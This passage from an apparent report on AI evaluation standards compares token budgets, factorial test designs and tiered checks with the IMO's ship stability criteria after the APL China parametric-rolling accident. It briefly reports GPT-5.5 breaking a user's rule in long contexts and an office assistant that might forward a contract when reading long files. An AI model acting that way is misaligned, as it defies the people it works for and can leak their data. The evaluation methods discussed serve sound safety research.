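Large token budgets also cost money. A test described by Jorgensen and colleagues has 107 tasks, each run five times. At AISI's average of $10 a run, the 535 runs would cost about $5,350 per model. That is a minor expense for a large developer, but it adds up for a small evaluator comparing thirty models.

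Irregular suggests choosing a budget by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an attempt with a small budget costs $1 and succeeds 2 per cent of the time, one with a medium budget costs $6 and succeeds a third of the time, and one with a large budget costs $10 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The costs per success are $50, $18 and $25 respectively. The medium budget has the lowest cost per success, but an evaluator looking for the most the model can do would still choose the large one.

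A fixed token cap keeps models comparable, so AISI still uses 2.5 million tokens to track its cyber trend, although it knows this cap understates what models can do. A lower cap also keeps good models from all scoring near 100 per cent, which would make them impossible to tell apart. *CT0* (2026) sets a stricter limit of one attempt with at most five steps, on the grounds that a score without a stated budget reflects the budget as much as the model.

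In a review of capability measures, METR (2026) accepts a single score at a fixed budget if the curve of score against budget has flattened, but not if it is still rising. A reader can't tell from one score whether the curve has flattened, and often can't find out the budget either. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported benchmark results, including developers' reports and public leaderboards, and found that 42 gave no token limit.

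Short tests can still be useful. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs, each stopped at 1 million tokens, were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. Those runs used at most 20 million tokens in total, compared with nearly 27 billion for the full test. But new models solved new tasks that were hard to predict from limited data, so a short test may correctly rank a new model above the last one without showing which dangerous tasks the new model can now complete.

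## Would specifying more variables make standards safer?

Testing every combination of conditions that might matter would be expensive. Five context lengths, four sets of tools, four scaffolds and three token budgets make 240 configurations. The 107-task test described earlier costs about $5,350 in one configuration, so running it in all 240 would cost nearly $1.3 million.

Evaluators can avoid some of this testing. An agent that solves a task after 3 million tokens would also have solved it under a limit of 10 million, so runs at the largest limit also give results for the smaller ones, unless the agent paces itself to the limit. That leaves 80 configurations. Evaluators could test only 13 in all by starting from one configuration and changing a single condition at a time, but they could then miss interactions between conditions. They would have missed GPT-5.5's rule-breaking, which appeared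 only when the history was long and the user had not restated the rule.

### Testing half of the combinations

A *factorial design* tests conditions in combination. Take five factors with two levels each, coded −1 and +1: context short or long (A), tools off or on (B), budget small or large (C), scaffold simple or elaborate (D), and safeguards on or off (E). There are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A *half fraction* uses only the 16 in which

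A × B × C × D × E = +1

To find the effect of context length, the evaluator subtracts the average result of the eight short-context settings from that of the eight long-context ones. Each group has the other four factors at their low and high levels equally often, so their separate effects cancel out. For the interaction between context and tools, the evaluator compares the eight settings where both factors are high or both are low (A × B = +1) with the eight where one is high and the other low (A × B = −1). The 16 settings give an overall average, five main effects and ten two-way interactions, without mixing any of them together.

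The half fraction needn't take more attempts than changing one condition at a time. With 1,600 attempts and a failure rate of about 10 per cent, an evaluator who tests a starting point and five single changes has about 267 attempts for each configuration, and the standard error of each effect is 2.6 percentage points. The half fraction uses every attempt to estimate every effect, so each comparison is between two groups of 800 attempts, and the standard error is 1.5 points. The extra work is mostly in setting up 16 configurations instead of six.

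The half fraction can mislead when three factors interact. Suppose an agent fails 2 per cent of the time, but 12 per cent when it has a long context, tools and a large budget together. In these 16 settings, A × B × C always equals D × E, so part of the effect shows up as a false 2.5-point interaction between scaffold and safeguards. Running the other 16 combinations would reveal the mistake.

Testing a variable at only two levels also can't show a curve. GPT-4.1-nano refused more harmful tasks as the padding grew to 200,000 tokens, then fewer at 800,000, so a test at only the shortest and longest lengths would miss the peak. A few runs at a middle value help. For token budgets, that value should be chosen on a logarithmic scale, because success rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget. Scaffolds have no middle value, though, and an evaluator who tested only ReAct and the multi-agent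 scaffold would have missed the large loss that Gringras found under map-reduce.

Better statistics can also reduce the number of test runs needed. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. The statistical method in NIST's *New Report* can get more precise results from the same runs, though it requires more assumptions about the data.

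### The storm that hit the APL China

Ship regulators have tried to include more variables through a *tiered standard*, which begins with a cheap check and requires an expensive one only if a design fails. One of the accidents behind this work happened in October 1998, when a storm caught the container ship APL China on its way from Taiwan to Seattle. (The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Parametric rolling* (2024) identifies the ship, which the main technical study does not name.)

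Older rules judged a ship mainly by how strongly it would right itself in calm water, with an extra check for wind and waves from the side. The usual measure of this righting strength is *metacentric height*, or GM. At small angles of tilt, doubling GM doubles the force that pushes a given ship upright.

The APL China's metacentric height (GM) was about 2 metres. Yet its officers reported rolls of 35 to 40 degrees, according to *An Investigation of Head-Sea Parametric Rolling* (France, Levadou and colleagues, 2001). Of almost 1,300 containers on deck, a third went overboard and another third were damaged. Model tests before construction had produced rolls of no more than 7 degrees in waves of up to 8 metres.

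The cause was *parametric rolling*. The ship had a wide, flared bow and a flat stern. When its ends sat in wave crests, the waterline was wider and the ship more stable, and when a crest was amidships, it was less stable. France and colleagues express this as

GM(t) = GM₀ × (1 + C cos ωt)

where GM₀ is the value in calm water, C is the fraction by which waves change it, and ω sets how often the ship meets them. The roll can grow if two waves pass during each complete roll, because the changes in stability then keep time with it. In one model test it grew from a few degrees to over 30 in five rolls.

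This ship took 25.7 seconds to complete a roll, so the dangerous interval between waves was about 12.9 seconds. A ship heading straight into waves of period T at speed U meets one every

T / (1 + 2πU/gT)

seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With 15.4-second waves, as in the worst of the storm, the interval is 10.8 seconds at 20 knots but 13.3 seconds at 7.5 knots. The master had slowed down and steered into the waves, an ordinary response to a storm, and this brought the timing close to the dangerous value. Slowing down also reduced the damping of the roll. In one pair of model tests in the same kind of sea, the model rolled to 34 degrees when it averaged about 5 knots and 17 degrees when it averaged about 10.

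Researchers had known about parametric rolling for decades, but designers considered it a danger mainly to smaller ships in waves from behind. France and colleagues found that no one had tested this class of ship for parametric rolling in waves from ahead.

### Five failure modes and several levels of checks

*Carderock Assists in Drafting Guidelines on Second-Generation Intact Stability* (Hurley, 2021) reports that the IMO published interim guidelines for trial use on 10 December 2020. The guidelines cover five ways a ship can get into trouble.

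| Failure mode | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Dead ship condition | A ship without power lies side-on to wind and waves |
| Excessive acceleration | A ship rolls so sharply that it throws people or cargo sideways |
| Pure loss of stability | A wave crest stays amidships long enough for the ship to lose much of its stability |
| Parametric rolling | Stability rises and falls in time with the roll |
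| Surf-riding and broaching | A wave from behind carries the ship along and may turn it sideways |

Level 1 is a quick calculation, mostly from the ship's shape and loading. Level 2 estimates how the ship would behave in many different seas and weights each by how often it occurs:

C = Σ WᵢCᵢ

Here Wᵢ is the share of time the sea is in state i, and Cᵢ is a failure score from 0 to 1 for that state. For the dead ship condition, the limit on C is 0.06. If a ship spent 90 per cent of its time in seas with a score of 0, 9 per cent in seas with a score of 0.2 and 1 per cent in seas with a score of 1, C would be 0.028, and the ship would pass.

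A ship that fails Level 2 can go on to *direct assessment*, a detailed simulation of its motion, or its owner can accept operational limits, such as a lower speed in certain waves. According to *Implementation of the IMO Second Generation Intact Stability Guidelines* (Marlantes, Kim and Hurt, 2021), all these routes have equal standing, so a ship that passes Level 1 needs no further analysis for that failure mode.

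### What trials of the criteria found

A tiered standard works only if the simpler check is stricter than the more detailed one. Otherwise a dangerous ship can pass the simpler check and never undergo the detailed one. Peters and Belenky (2019) wrote that reports of inconsistency between the levels were "fairly frequent" once systematic trials began.

Schrøter, Lützen and colleagues (2017), in *Sample Applications of the Second Generation Intact Stability Criteria*, tested a draft of the criteria on 17 existing ships. Level 2 was stricter than Level 1 in roughly half of the cases. For most ships, the draft criteria also gave more than one limit on GM at the same draught, so a ship could pass at one GM, fail at a slightly higher one, and pass again at one higher still. No ship met every criterion in the conditions it was already approved to sail in. The trial couldn't show whether the ships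 were less safe than their approvals implied or the draft criteria were too strict.

The new detail included a formula for roll damping, but at some draughts all 17 ships fell outside its valid range. A longer standard can therefore have the same flaw as the lifeboat table, but inside a formula, where fewer people will notice it.

Other trials found the first level too strict. Grinnaert, Billard and Laurens (2016) calculated limits for five types of ship and found that the first-level check for pure loss of stability and parametric rolling seemed to give an excessive margin in many cases. Being too strict is safer than missing a dangerous ship, but it means more designs need the more laborious second-level check.

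The 2020 version did better in a small trial. Marlantes and colleagues wrote two separate programs and applied them to four vessels, including one of the APL China's class. Both programs produced the same result on every check. The APL China's class passed the dead ship checks at both levels, including a Level 1 check that the IMO had adopted in 1985, but failed both checks for parametric rolling. It also failed Level 1 for pure loss of stability and then passed Level 2, which is how the tiers should work. These results are encouraging, but researchers had already used this hull in many studies, so it was not a new test case.

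For another container ship, one program's parametric-rolling index was almost twice the other's. Both values were over the limit, but a ship nearer the limit might pass with one program and fail with the other. The criteria can also conflict. A higher GM reduces the risk of parametric rolling but increases the risk of excessive acceleration, so some ships may have no loading condition that satisfies every criterion.

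Tiered checks could save AI regulators a lot of money. If 30 of 100 systems failed a €5,000 first check and went on to a €100,000 second check, and five of those failed and went on to a €2 million full assessment, the total would be €13.5 million. Giving all 100 systems the full assessment would cost €200 million.

However, a refusal test on short questions would be a poor first tier, because a model that passes it may still fail a longer one. It would be better to check first what the system has access to. If the office assistant has no email account or other way to send data out, it can't forward a contract, however it responds to a long file. It could then skip the long-file test, but it would still need others, such as a test of whether its summaries are accurate.

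### Other ways to deal with a missing variable

A standards body can also protect people from a variable without setting a limit on it. The table compares five ways of doing this.

| Remedy | Engineering precedent | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Larger margin | Stronger container lashings than the expected roll requires | Assume the model can do more than the test showed |
| Stated domain of validity | Wind codes that send unusual buildings to a wind tunnel | Approve the model only for the tested context length and tools |
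| Worst-case testing | Testing some hull steel at −40°C | Test with the best scaffold, a large budget and no safeguards |
| Results as a curve | Charts of safe speeds and headings for a ship's master | Plot failures against context length, or success against budget |
| Retesting after a change | Repeating a passenger ship's stability test if its weight changes | Repeat the test when someone adds a tool or a longer context window |

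A larger margin is simple but can be expensive. In one analysis of the APL China's class, the load on the corner posts of a container stack was 75 per cent of their breaking strength under the design rules and 124 per cent in the storm. Keeping it at 75 per cent in the storm would have required posts about 65 per cent stronger. France and colleagues expected such a change to have major economic implications, and advised designers to shape the hull to avoid parametric rolling instead.

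Safety margins suit capability tests better than refusal tests. A larger token budget usually raises a capability score, so a regulator can at least adjust a small-budget score in the right direction. AISI's larger budget raised time horizons about six- or sevenfold, so a regulator could multiply small-budget time horizons by ten to be cautious, but would have to recheck that multiplier with each new generation of models. Refusals can become more or less common in long contexts, so no such multiplier works for them.

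A standard can easily state which designs it covers. ASCE 7, the American load standard, limits its ordinary wind calculations to regularly shaped buildings that aren't prone to effects such as flutter, and designers of other buildings generally need wind tunnel tests. The IMO's older stability check for wind and waves had no comparable safeguard for novel ships. Szozda, in *Examples of weaknesses of the 2nd Generation Intact Stability Criteria*, notes that the check's numbers came from a particular sample of ships and that no one knows how safe it makes new designs.

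Software makes such limits easier to enforce. A ship can't avoid every storm, but an assistant tested with files of up to 50,000 tokens can reject longer ones, or lose access to email while it reads a document from outside the office. These limits protect the office even if no one there reads the test report. They also make the product less useful, so the developer has a reason to test longer files and raise the limit.

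Worst-case testing suits a regulator worried about determined attackers, but there may be no single worst case. GPT-4.1-nano refused least in short contexts and Grok 4 Fast in long ones. Searching for the worst result also produces false alarms. If an agent's true failure rate were 2 per cent in all 240 configurations and an evaluator made 50 attempts in each, the evaluator would have a 54 per cent chance of seeing a rate of at least 10 per cent in at least one configuration. The evaluator should therefore retest the worst configuration before reporting it.

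A curve gives more information than a pass mark, and buyers can read off the result for their own conditions. France and colleagues recommended giving ships' masters diagrams of safe and unsafe combinations of speed and heading in different seas. But a curve that stops at 100,000 tokens doesn't show what happens at 200,000, and a regulator still has to decide which point is acceptable.

Retesting is the best protection against changes that no one foresaw, if the rule says what triggers it. The SOLAS convention requires a check of a passenger ship's empty weight at least every five years, and a new stability test if the weight has changed by more than 2 per cent. An AI rule could similarly require a new test if the context window doubles or the system gains a tool that can send data out. But customers make many of these changes after buying a product, and the developer may never hear about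 them. A list of triggers can also omit a change that matters. AISI's judgement that internet access was safe in its cyber tests went out of date because the models improved, even though the permission had not changed.

### The case against longer standards

Longer standards cost small firms a larger share of their revenue. A €500,000 set of tests costs 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns €500 million and 10 per cent for one that earns €5 million. The ship criteria also require expertise. According to Marlantes and colleagues, the full Level 2 check for parametric rolling needs a simulation that most ordinary stability software can't run, and repeating it across a large range of loadings is impractical. Tiers help small firms whose products pass the first check. Exempting all small firms would save them more, but a small firm can sell a dangerous model. Public funding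 for the expensive tests would be fairer and would give the regulator a reason to keep them short.

A longer list can also encourage box-ticking, and each new input gives a company another number to choose in its own favour. Roll damping, for example, is hard to predict, and Marlantes and colleagues warn that it leaves "great room for variability of results". Josipovic's *Application of the Second Generation Intact Stability Criteria in Freeboard Assessment* recommends defining some Level 2 steps more precisely to reduce errors. More precise definitions would make the criteria harder to manipulate, but also longer.

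To shorten testing, a regulator could publish all 240 configurations and choose 16 at random after the developer submits the model. The developer would then have little reason to prepare for only a few configurations. If a model were unsafe in 24 of the 240, the regulator would have a more than 80 per cent chance of picking at least one of those, but would still need to test it enough times to see the failure.

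Detailed rules can also go out of date quickly. In January 2026 an IMO subcommittee's work plan included possible revisions to the stability code for ships that use wind propulsion, according to DNV's *IMO Sub-Committee on ship design and construction (SDC 12)*. AI scaffolds change much faster than ships. But short standards go out of date too, as the very short lifeboat table did. A sensible compromise is to keep the main duty general, as the EU Code does, and put the specific context lengths and budgets in an annex with an expiry date.

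The loss of comparability is harder to avoid. If one developer tests with email and another with a web browser, a buyer can't tell which model is safer. Every developer could run the same few core configurations and add others to suit its product. Developers would still focus mostly on the core, as carmakers did on the driver's side in crash tests, so part of it should change from year to year.

Another argument, from statistics, is that a committee with little data may predict better with fewer variables. This is a good reason not to set a precise limit on context length before anyone has enough results to justify one, but a weaker reason not to test long contexts, since those tests would supply the missing data.

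### Has added complexity improved safety?

There is little direct evidence that specifying more variables makes standards safer. Most studies of the ship criteria test whether the calculations agree, which is necessary but doesn't show that fewer ships lose cargo. In October 2021, ten months after the IMO published the guidelines, the ZIM Kingston rolled 36 degrees off British Columbia and lost 109 containers. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M21P0297* attributed this to parametric rolling. The accident is weak evidence about the guidelines, which were still on trial, but it shows that the danger remained.

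The better evidence is for adding one well-chosen condition, such as the small-overlap crash test. Drivers of cars that did well in that test were less likely to die in frontal crashes. But it was a single test aimed at a known kind of injury, so it doesn't show that long codes are safer than short ones. The toughness test for ship steel is weaker evidence, because other changes had already reduced the fractures.

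The question is hard to settle when accidents are rare. Suppose that one ship in 1,000 has an accident each year and a new rule halves the rate. Researchers would need about 47,000 ship-years of records from before the rule, and as many from after it, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Over that time, ships, routes and weather forecasts would change too, and any of them could affect the accident rate.

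AI evaluators could get a partial answer much sooner, because they can repeat a test thousands of times without waiting for accidents. They could assess the same twenty systems under a short standard and a long one, then run them in configurations that neither standard covered. If the long standard predicted the new failures no better than the short one, its extra variables would not be worth including.
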